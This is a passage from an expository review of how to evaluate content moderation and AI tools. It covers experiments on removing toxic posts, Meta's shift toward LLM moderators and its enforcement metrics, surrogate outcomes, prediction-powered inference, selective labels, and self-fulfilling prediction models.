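Deletion roughly halved violations in the first week, while people wrote about a third less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users gradually became as active as before but continued to break fewer rules. The evidence for the lasting drop in violations is strong, but the return to normal activity is less certain because the interval around the 28-day estimate includes a loss of ten posts and comments per person.

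The effect on other people in short threads suggests that deleting one threat can stop a conversation from getting worse. Longer threads showed no clear effect, but the intervals were wide. Hiding a comment, which Facebook does at a lower score, did not noticeably change anyone's later behaviour. Deletion may have had more effect than hiding because Facebook sends a warning when it deletes a comment, but the study could not separate the warning from the deletion. Hiding can still keep readers from seeing the comment.

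These results apply only to comments near the threshold, not to blatant threats that score far above it. The study may underestimate the effect of deletion because Facebook was already hiding most comments just below the deletion threshold, so the comparison is with hiding rather than with no action. It may also overestimate the effect because it counts only violations that Facebook caught. Someone who learned to make the same threat in words that the classifier misses would appear to have improved. A platform could check for this by having people label a random sample of users' later comments.

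### Hiding and reranking posts in people's feeds

Researchers outside the platforms have also randomised what people see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a random group over six weeks. The study had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). In an early draft, the researchers report that the extension classified as toxic 6.6% of the content it would otherwise have displayed.

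Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that people who saw less toxic content wrote less of it themselves, but also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A separate survey experiment suggests that toxicity arouses curiosity. Participants in the main experiment had agreed to install a browser extension that filtered toxic content, so they may not be typical, and the extension could not filter what they saw in phone apps. An experiment on 742 people also cannot show what would happen if everybody on a platform saw less abuse. Participants' friends might then behave differently too, which could make the effect on toxicity larger.

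A platform can also show hostile posts lower in the feed instead of hiding them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X. The researchers used an LLM to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then randomly increased or decreased how many of these posts people saw. The reranking changed participants' feelings towards the opposing party, and exposure to the hostile posts immediately increased sadness and anger. Because the experiment measured people's own feelings, it came closer to measuring harm than any count of removals could. Ten days is too short to show whether the changes last.

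### Exposure, expression and continued use

Reducing exposure to abuse can conflict with keeping people on the platform, as the browser-extension experiment shows. If a company judged moderation by time spent or advertisements viewed, it might reject a filter that spared its users a great deal of abuse. The drop in time spent could be temporary, or abuse could drive people away over several years, but a six-week experiment is too short to test either possibility.

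Moderation can also conflict with free expression. Suppose a platform raises the confidence threshold at which the filter with 8% precision removes posts. The filter's recall falls from 90% to 60%, and its false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.02%. Out of a million posts, it now removes 600 that break the rules and 200 that don't, so its precision rises to 75%. It leaves up 9,790 more permitted posts, but also 300 more that break the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many people see those 300 posts and how the platform weighs abuse against wrongful removals.

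### Meta's change of policy in 2025

Meta made a change of this kind in January 2025. It continued to search automatically for illegal content and severe violations, but relied more on user reports for other violations. It switched off some error-prone systems and raised the thresholds of others. By the end of March, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

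A company can halve its wrong removals without becoming more accurate, by removing half as many posts. If 150 of every 1,000 removals are wrong, removing only 500 posts at the same error rate reduces the wrong removals to 75. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta's mistakes fell partly because it looked for fewer violations.

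Meta's estimates of precision suggest a more modest improvement. Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported global precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision by mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If all these figures cover the same kinds of removal, the share of wrong removals fell from 10–20% to 8–9%.

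Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Because people posted hundreds of billions of items, even this small share could amount to many wrongful removals. For example, 0.1% of 200 billion items would be 200 million.

Fewer removals could also mean that people see more harmful content. Meta said prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose much more over the following year, though each report compared only recent quarters. The table gives the Facebook figures.

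| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024** | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| **January–March 2025** | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| **July–September 2025** | 0.19–0.20% | Better training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| **October–December 2025** | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
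| **April–June 2026** | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

Measured prevalence tripled in about 18 months, but Meta changed its labelling during that time, so the figures don't show that people saw three times as much violent content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed an earlier rise in the same category to better labelling. The company could separate the effect of the labelling change from any change in exposure by having reviewers relabel an old sample under the new procedure and publishing both results. Even then, a comparison between quarters could not separate the effect of the policy from that of wars, elections and other news.

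Mistakes can also increase suddenly without affecting a quarterly average much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period. The report does not give the number of people affected.

Meta writes the rules, trains the people who label the samples, and publishes the results. If it permits something it used to prohibit, prevalence falls even though people see the same posts. Outside scrutiny has been limited. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) explains that the company once asked a group of experts whether its published metrics were meaningful, but did not ask them to audit its labelling.

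The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a much more worrying conclusion than Meta. Its report, described in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, found a sharp rise in the volume of threats, harassment and hate speech after the change. Both accounts could be correct, because the volume of abuse can quadruple while its share of views barely changes if few people see the additional posts. The targets of those posts may still see them, which an average over all users would hide.

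### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now giving LLMs much of this work. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, its systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system reduced views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations by 7%. The 7% figure comes closest to measuring impact because it is based on what people saw, but Meta did not describe the comparison group.

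The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that LLMs replaced about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025. The company planned to raise the share above 90% for some content types. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Models trained this way may also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

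Meta says that its LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems often misunderstand nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. If 90% of human reviewers' mistakes were in languages where LLMs make 20% fewer, and 10% were in languages where LLMs make 50% more, total mistakes would still fall by 13%. Publishing results for each language would show whether this is happening.

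Using AI for appeals can also hide mistakes. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to another AI system. In March, Meta had said that people would continue to play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. If the same kind of model handles both the ban and the appeal, it may repeat the error, and fewer appeals will succeed even though accuracy has not improved.

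Prevalence estimates could have the same weakness. Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, Meta credits LLMs with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The reduction may be real, but if the measurement changed in the same period, the figures are not fully comparable. Suppose 0.10% of views are of content that breaks a rule, including 0.03% that are of content neither the enforcement model nor the measurement model recognises. If the platform removed all the other violating content, it would report a prevalence of zero while people continued to see the content it had missed. Human reviewers therefore need to label at least part of the sample without seeing the model's label.

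### What the law requires platforms to measure

US law does not require platforms to measure any of this. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives them broad discretion over moderation and does not hold them accountable for how well it works, as *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) points out.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. The regulator, Ofcom, advises large or higher-risk services in its codes of practice to set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation. Ofcom can also require designated services to publish transparency reports. These may have to cover how many users are likely to have encountered illegal content, which is a measure of exposure.

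The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly covers volume and speed. Platforms must report how many notices they receive, how many items they act on, and how long they take to respond to notices. They must also report indicators of how accurate their automated systems are, including the error rate. The largest platforms have to assess the risks their services create, take effective measures against them, and pay for independent audits. These duties concern effects, but the Act does not prescribe a measure of exposure for comparing platforms.

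The DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe 24 hours as the current EU limit. It requires platforms to act "expeditiously" on illegal content they know about. Germany previously required them to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down because platforms would have had to act before a judge could decide whether the content was illegal.

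In ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), Truong and colleagues argue that the Act's reporting duties provide little insight into moderation decisions. The EU database shows when a user posted an item and when the platform removed it, but not how many people saw it or when the platform first learned of it. They recommend adding both. Researchers could then calculate views before removal and tell whether a platform was slow to find illegal content or slow to act on it.

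## Outcomes that arrive late: surrogates and partial follow-up

Suppose a hospital tests whether a tool that summarises patients' records reduces the number of patients who return within 90 days of leaving. It randomly decides which patients' doctors get a summary, and on day 112 of the trial it must decide whether to keep the tool. By then 10,000 patients have gone home, but only the 2,000 or so who left in the first 22 days have completed the 90-day follow-up. For all 10,000, the hospital has early measures, such as whether the discharge note has a complete drug list and whether someone booked a follow-up appointment.

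If about 20% of patients normally return, the 2,000 known outcomes can measure the tool's effect only to within 3.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Waiting 90 more days for the other 8,000 would reduce that margin to 1.6 points. Accounting for similarities between patients of the same doctor would widen both margins. The hospital could instead use the early measures, either to replace the missing outcomes or to make the estimate from the known ones more precise.

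### Prentice's condition and the surrogate index

A *surrogate* is an early measure that researchers use to predict the treatment effect on a later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for one: among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment should make no further difference to the outcome. Later versions, such as the one in Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, also take account of what was known about each patient beforehand. In symbols, the version for averages is:

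E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

Y is whether the patient returns within 90 days, T is whether the doctor had a summary, S is the set of early measures, and X is earlier facts such as age and diagnosis. E[Y | S, X] is the average of Y among patients with the same S and X. The equation means that these patients return equally often whether or not the doctor had a summary.

If this holds, the hospital can use the known outcomes to work out how S and X relate to the risk of returning, and predict that risk for all 10,000 patients. This prediction is called a *surrogate index*. The tool's estimated effect is the average predicted risk with the tool minus the average without it. Combining many early measures makes the condition more plausible, because together they are more likely to capture everything the tool does.

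### How an early measure can miss part of the effect

The condition fails if the tool affects patients by a route that the early measures don't capture. Suppose the only early measure is whether the note has a complete drug list. The tool makes complete lists more common, but it also makes notes longer, so family doctors more often overlook a blood test that the patient still needs.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
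|---|---|---|
| **Notes with a complete drug list** | 50% | 75% |
| **Patients who return, if the list is complete** | 16% | 19% |
| **Patients who return, if it is incomplete** | 24% | 27% |
| **All patients who return** | 20% | 21% |

A surrogate index based on records from before the tool was introduced would predict that 18% of patients return when the tool is used (0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 24%), a fall of 2 points. The rate actually rises by 1 point. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*. An index based on current patients in both groups would still predict a fall of 1.8 points.

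An early measure can also mislead when it shares a cause with the outcome. Careful doctors write complete notes and also give better care, so before the tool arrived, patients with complete notes did better partly because their doctors were more careful. Software that fills in the drug list doesn't make a doctor more careful, but the index would include the whole difference in its estimate of the software's benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even when the treatment works entirely through the early measures.

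The usual check is whether the treatment still predicts the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate. This requires many patients with known outcomes. Of the 2,000 patients who have reached day 90, about 1,250 would have complete drug lists. Among those 1,250, the margin of error on the difference between 19% and 16% would be more than 4 points, so the hospital could easily miss the difference.

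Medicine has many examples of failed surrogates. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, note that the drugs flecainide and encainide reduced minor disturbances of heart rhythm but increased deaths. Liu and colleagues cite the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which US regulators approved because it reduced plaque in the brain, although its two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients. A surrogate can also miss a real benefit if the treatment works by a route the surrogate doesn't measure.

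### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the early measures without relying on Prentice's condition. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed making predictions for every case, measuring how wrong they are where the truth is known, and correcting the overall estimate accordingly. Survey statisticians have used a similar method since the 1970s. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ (lambda), which controls how much the predictions count. For a treatment effect, the formula is:

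Estimated effect = effect among patients with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect in all patients − predicted effect in patients with known outcomes)

Suppose a program uses the early measures to predict whether each patient will return. Among the 2,000 patients with known outcomes, the share who returned was 1.0 percentage point lower with the tool, while the program had predicted a share 0.6 points lower. For all 10,000 patients, it predicts a share 0.9 points lower. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is:

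−1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.9 − (−0.6)) = −1.15 percentage points

The early measures improved less among the 2,000 patients than among all 10,000, so the observed fall of 1.0 point probably understates the effect a little. The estimate would be −1.0 with λ at 0, which leaves out the predictions, and −1.3 with λ at 1, which includes the whole gap between the two predicted effects.

PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the confidence interval as narrow as possible. When the two groups are similar, this value is the slope of the line that relates actual outcomes to predicted ones. Suppose 60% of the patients the program predicts will return do so, compared with 10% of the others. The difference is 50 percentage points, so λ is 0.5. If the predictions were worthless, λ would be close to 0 and the hospital would in effect be using the known outcomes alone.

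The table compares the methods using these figures. The surrogate index converts the 0.9-point fall in predicted returns into a 0.45-point fall in actual returns (0.9 × 0.5) and makes no further correction.

| Method | Estimated change in the share who return | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Known outcomes only** | −1.0 points | −4.5 to 2.5 |
| **PPI++** | −1.15 points | −4.3 to 2.0 |
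| **Surrogate index** | −0.45 points | −1.2 to 0.3 |

PPI++ narrows the interval by only about a tenth, even though this program predicts returns well. The surrogate index gives a much narrower interval, but that interval doesn't account for the possibility that the tool also affects returns in ways the surrogates don't capture.

### Why the followed-up patients must resemble the rest

PPI++ assumes that the patients with known outcomes are like a random sample of all the patients, but at this hospital they are the ones who left first. If doctors needed a few weeks to learn to use the tool, its effect on these patients would be smaller than on later ones. Something similar happened in the first Kenyan study of AI Consult, where treatment errors fell much more after the clinics began coaching their staff.

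Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, simulated a treatment whose benefit grew over time by a route that the early measure missed. When only the earliest 20% of outcomes were known, PPI++ underestimated the effect by 34%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 57% of the time. When the known outcomes were a random 20% instead, the intervals contained it 95% of the time.

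A change in the mix of patients causes less error. In another of Chen's simulations, early participants differed from later ones, but the relation between the early measure and the outcome stayed the same. Using the known outcomes alone underestimated the effect by 47%, while PPI++ underestimated it by 5%. The hospital can check for such a change by comparing the ages, diagnoses and early measures of patients who left early and late. But this comparison can't show whether the tool's effect on returns has changed. If that seems likely, the hospital should present its result as the effect on the early patients only.

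### Chen's comparison of the methods

Chen compared seven estimators in eleven simulated settings, running some of them 2,000 times. The estimators included the surrogate index, PPI++ and one that used only the known outcomes. When Prentice's condition held and 20% of outcomes were known, the surrogate index reduced the typical error by about two thirds compared with using the known outcomes alone, and PPI++ reduced it by less than 30%.

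In a simulated six-week experiment, PPI++ shortened the wait by about half a week, compared with three and a half weeks for a valid surrogate index. Teams that want an early answer therefore have a strong incentive to trust the index.

Chen then let part of the effect bypass the early measure. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true effect in a study of 10,000 people. The last column shows how often a warning test found that the surrogate index and PPI++ differed by more than chance would explain.

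| Share of the effect that bypasses the early measure | Surrogate index | PPI++ | Warning test raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 94.8% | 95.2% | 6% |
| **20%** | 68.2% | 95.5% | 13% |
| **40%** | 2.1% | 95.7% | 63% |

If a team used the surrogate index whenever the test detected no error, its reported intervals would contain the true effect only about 70% of the time in both the 20% and 40% cases. A larger study doesn't solve this. It lets the test detect smaller errors, but it also narrows the intervals, so a smaller error is enough to make them exclude the true effect.

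### Two commercial experiments

Chen also used data from an experiment in which a retailer had sent marketing emails to a randomly chosen subset of 64,000 customers. The early measure was whether a customer visited the website, and the outcome was whether they bought something. Chen repeated the following test 500 times: hide 80% of the purchase records at random, estimate the effect of the emails with each method, and compare the estimates with the result from the full data.

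The surrogate index was 24.9% too low on average, and its 95% intervals contained the full-data result only 7.2% of the time. The warning test raised an alarm in 11% of the repetitions. PPI++ was less than 2% off on average, and its intervals contained the full-data result 97.2% of the time, but its estimates were only about 3% more precise than estimates that ignored the website visits.

The emails raised the share of customers who visited the site by 6.1 percentage points, and about 6.2% of all visitors bought something. Multiplying the two gives an estimated rise in purchases of 0.38 percentage points. The actual rise was 0.50 points, because the emails also made visitors more likely to buy. Among visitors, 6.4% of those who had received an email bought something, compared with 5.4% of those who had not. Ignoring this difference made the estimate about a quarter too low.

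PPI++ failed in a different way when purchases were rare. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, two or three users in every thousand bought anything. Chen drew random samples of 30,000 users and again hid 80% of the outcomes. The 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the full-data result only 85.0% of the time. Only 15% of users were in the comparison group, so a typical sample had fewer than two known purchases there. The usual formulas for confidence intervals don't work with so few events, and better predictions wouldn't fix that.

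### Applying the results to medicine and moderation

None of the tests involved patients or moderated posts. The retail and advertising data are commercial, and Chen's only other real data came from a job-training experiment with 445 people. The retail experiment recorded visits and purchases over the same two weeks, so it tested the use of a proxy but not a long delay. The 24.9% error is specific to those emails and customers. The general result, that a surrogate index misses effects that bypass its early measures, is mathematical and applies in any field. PPI++ should also work in medicine and moderation if several conditions hold.

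Everyone in the study must have a well-defined outcome. A patient who dies at home can't return to hospital, so a tool that increased deaths could appear to reduce readmissions. Counting readmission or death as a single outcome avoids this. A platform that measures repeat offences only among users whose posts it removed has a similar problem, because a new filter changes who those users are. The platform should count later violations by all users in the experiment.

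Each group also needs enough known events. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 2.0% of the control group, and 0.4% died or were admitted to hospital. With outcomes for only a fifth of that group, the researchers would have had about 19 treatment failures and four admissions or deaths. Nineteen failures might be enough for a rough estimate, but four admissions or deaths would not be.

Chen's formulas also treat people as independent, which they are not when a hospital randomises doctors or when a platform's users affect one another.

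### Predictions based on older patients

If the hospital had to decide before any patient reached day 90, it would have to base its predictions entirely on earlier patients. That requires a further assumption, *comparability*, which means that patients with the same early measures must have the same risk in the old data as in the new (*The Proximal Surrogate Index*, 2026). The hospital could not check this assumption, and it could not use PPI++, which needs some known outcomes from the current study.

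A language system can break comparability by working as intended. Before the tool is introduced, a complete note is a sign of a careful doctor, but it no longer is once software completes the notes. Chen simulated a milder problem, in which the link between the early measure and the outcome became 40% stronger after researchers built the surrogate index. Intervals from the old index contained the true effect only 31% of the time.

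An AI model can predict outcomes accurately and still misestimate a treatment's effect. Dean and colleagues studied models that predict a patient's later health from measurements taken before and after treatment. In one simulation, two models were equally accurate, each explaining about 51% of the variation in outcomes. One precisely measured the feature that the treatment changed, and its estimate of the treatment effect was almost exactly right. The other measured that feature poorly and an unrelated one well, and it underestimated the effect by about four-fifths.

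Dean and colleagues also tested the approach on real patients, using a model that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms. The patients had breast cancer and had received one of two drugs known to raise the risk of heart failure. The uncorrected predictions were closer to the estimates from a conventional analysis for one drug than for the other, perhaps because the drugs harm the heart in different ways. After the team corrected the predictions using the true outcomes of half the patients, the results were consistent with the conventional estimates for both drugs. This is encouraging, but the patients in the conventional analysis were not randomised, so it is an imperfect standard.

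A hospital should be especially wary of a model that predicts readmissions from clinical notes, because if the summary tool changes how doctors write, it can lower the predicted risk without any change in the patient.

Liu and colleagues propose a safer way to use surrogates. Their method calculates several estimates that rely on different surrogates, plus one that does not assume Prentice's condition, and picks the one with the smallest estimated error. In large samples, it should do no worse on average than the estimate without the assumption. Chen's results give reason for caution in smaller samples. A different method, which blended the surrogate index with PPI++ according to how much their estimates differed, was still 10.7% off on the retail data because the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

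### Long-run experiments

Online platforms have the most experience comparing early effects with late ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

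The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the same measure taken earlier. For instance, a team can use the effect on platform use after a week to predict the effect after six months. Many experts distrusted indices based on past user behaviour, since people with more free time use a platform more both now and later. They preferred indices based on past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long ones.

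The exceptions matter for content moderation because the effects of changing content quality are among the most likely to reverse. For a random group of users, Facebook once switched off some of the signals that lowered the ranking of clickbait and similar material. Those users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. The drop in use that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when they hid toxic posts might also reverse.

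The workshop's conclusions are limited evidence. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that few systematic data on long-run effects are public, and that platforms usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large. The experts also mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, which is easier than estimating the size of an effect. Their outcomes were mainly business measures, such as continued use, which can rise even when users are worse off. Still, these experts, whose employers depend on fast experiments, concluded that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

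Some effects of language systems may appear only after repeated use. A doctor who relies on summaries for a year might become worse at finding things in the full record, which no test on the first day could reveal. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call on researchers to track such changes in users, including loneliness, emotional dependence and loss of skills. The randomised trials of chatbots that they describe lasted 3 to 12 weeks.

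Longer studies also lose more participants, so some outcomes will still be missing however long researchers wait. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that models could estimate people's psychological state from their conversations, but warn that such estimates are only weak approximations. The estimates would be surrogates, and researchers would need to check them against what later happened to the same people.

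### Whether to wait

The hospital's early results don't establish that the tool helps, whichever method the hospital uses. But it can give every doctor the tool on day 112 instead of waiting three months, and withdraw it if the full results are bad. It can still collect those results because the 10,000 patients have already gone home and can be followed after the rollout. A platform testing a new feed has less freedom, because giving everyone the new feed removes the comparison group.

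When the known outcomes resemble a random sample and include enough events, Chen recommends choosing PPI++ in advance as the main analysis and using the surrogate index as a secondary analysis.

| | Wait for all outcomes | Use partial follow-up (PPI++) | Use a surrogate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it makes sense** | A mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, or there are too few events so far | A decision is due and both groups already have enough known events | A decision is due before outcomes arrive, and it would be easy to reverse |
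| **What must be true** | Few people drop out, and the system stays much the same | People with known outcomes resemble the rest, including in how the system affects them | The early measures capture the whole effect, and any older data still apply |
| **Main danger** | People miss a benefit, or suffer harm, in the meantime | The interval may still be too wide to settle the question | The answer may be precise but wrong |
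| **Result for the hospital** | An estimate to within 1.6 points, 90 days later | −1.15 points (−4.3 to 2.0) | −0.45 points (−1.2 to 0.3) |

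## Outcomes that are never observed: hidden cases, bounds and audits

Waiting for an outcome helps only if somebody will eventually see it. A platform that deletes a post can't see whom the post would have hurt, and a clinic may never learn that a patient it sent home got worse.

### Three kinds of missing outcome

Sometimes the outcome exists but nobody has measured it. Most patients in the first Kenyan study of AI Consult, for example, had no follow-up data. Researchers can fix this by trying hard to reach a random sample of the missing patients. Statistical corrections can also help if the records show what made some people easier to follow up. In one of Chen's simulations, where follow-up depended on the early measure, using only the known outcomes underestimated the effect by 4.7% to 8.5%. A method that correctly modelled each person's chance of follow-up was less than 2% off.

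In other cases, the system's action prevents the outcome. Once a platform has removed a post, nobody can count the people who would have read it. Extra follow-up can't solve this, so evaluators must either find similar cases in which nobody acted or accept a range of possible answers.

Other outcomes exist only for some people. Chen's example is satisfaction with a purchase, which only buyers can have. Suppose a platform tests a new filter by comparing two groups of 1,000 users. Without the filter, 800 users remain after three months, and all rate the platform 8 out of 10. With the filter, 800 users again stay and give an 8, but 100 who would otherwise have left also stay, and they give a 4. The average rating falls from 8 to 7.6 although nobody is less satisfied.

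The platform can avoid this by choosing an outcome that every user has, such as whether they stayed and gave a rating of at least 7 (80% in both groups). If it needs the effect on the ratings themselves, it can calculate a range by *trimming*. Assuming that the filter drives nobody away, 100 of the 900 remaining users would have left without it, but the platform doesn't know which 100. Dropping the lowest 100 ratings gives an average of 8, and dropping the highest 100 gives 7.5. The filter's effect on the average rating among people who would have stayed anyway is therefore between −0.5 and 0.

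### Selective labels

Data have *selective labels* when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment records who was right. It had no such records for loans that the AI would have approved but the officer refused, because those loans were never made.

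Selective labels can make a system look accurate by hiding its errors. Suppose a language model reads 1,000 referral letters and recommends a scan for 200 patients, of whom 60 turn out to have cancer. Another 40 patients have cancer but don't get a scan. The hospital's records contain 60 cancers, and the model flagged every one of them, so its recall seems to be 100% when it is really 60%. Some of the 40 will come back with symptoms, but perhaps years later or to a different hospital. The records do show the model's precision (60 of 200, or 30%), because every patient it flagged had a scan.

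Hidden cases can differ from visible ones with the same recorded characteristics, though evaluators often assume they are alike. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson explain why in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (2024). A doctor may order a test because a patient looks ill or is in pain, and not write that down. Untested patients with the same record are then probably healthier than those who were tested. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova point out that some cases have no visible counterpart. If every reviewer removes a certain kind of post, none stays up for comparison.

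### Bounds and audit samples

Suppose a filter removes 200 of 1,000 comments before anyone has read them, and moderators find that 40 of the other 800 are harmful. The overall rate of harmful comments is then between 4% (40/1,000), if none of the removed comments was harmful, and 24% (240/1,000), if all of them were. These limits, called *bounds*, require no assumptions about the removed comments. The gap between them equals the share of comments that are hidden (here 20 percentage points), so collecting more comments narrows it only if a smaller share is hidden.

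An *audit sample* narrows the range quickly. If the platform has kept copies, reviewers can read a random 50 of the 200 removed comments. Suppose they find that 30 (60%) are harmful. The estimated overall rate is:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

The 95% margin of error is 0.2 × 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval is roughly 13% to 19%. The audit also shows that about 40% of the filter's removals were wrong.

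The 50 comments must be a random sample. If the reviewers had picked the ones that looked worst, they would know that 30 removed comments were harmful and 20 were not, but any number of the other 150 could be harmful, so the bounds would be 7% and 22%.

Audits are harder when harm is rare, because the reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real cases. If two of 1,000 comments are harmful and reviewers find both but also wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, they will report about 12, six times the true number. A second reviewer should therefore check every comment the first marks as harmful.

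Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds too. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. With no further information, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.5% (no untested woman had cancer) to 50.5% (all of them did). Published statistics suggest a rate of about 2%, which implies that roughly 1% of the untested women had cancer. This estimate depends heavily on the published rate. If the true overall rate were 2.5%, about 2% of the untested women would have had cancer.

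### Predictions that make themselves come true

Acting on a prediction can make it come true and so hide the harm it causes. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

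1. The hospital has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second survive for six months. A model correctly learns these rates from past records.
2. The hospital starts using the model and treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, which means those with slow-growing tumours.
3. Radiotherapy doesn't work against slow-growing tumours, so 70% of those patients would have survived without it. It does work against fast-growing tumours, and without it only 30% of those patients survive.
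4. The hospital checks whether the model still distinguishes between patients who live and patients who die. It does so better than before.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Survivors with slow-growing tumours** | 700 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| **Survivors with fast-growing tumours** | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| **AUC** | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises because 200 more patients died and the model had already given all of them the worse prognosis.

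Comparing predicted survival rates with actual ones would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived. But a helpful model can fail the same check. If a model predicts that 30% of a group will return to hospital, and the hospital responds with extra care that reduces this to 15%, the prediction looks wrong. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might then switch it off.

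van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Their simulations show that the problem doesn't require extreme treatment effects, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals. The same argument would apply to a language model that predicted survival from patients' notes. The researchers recommend cluster-randomised trials.

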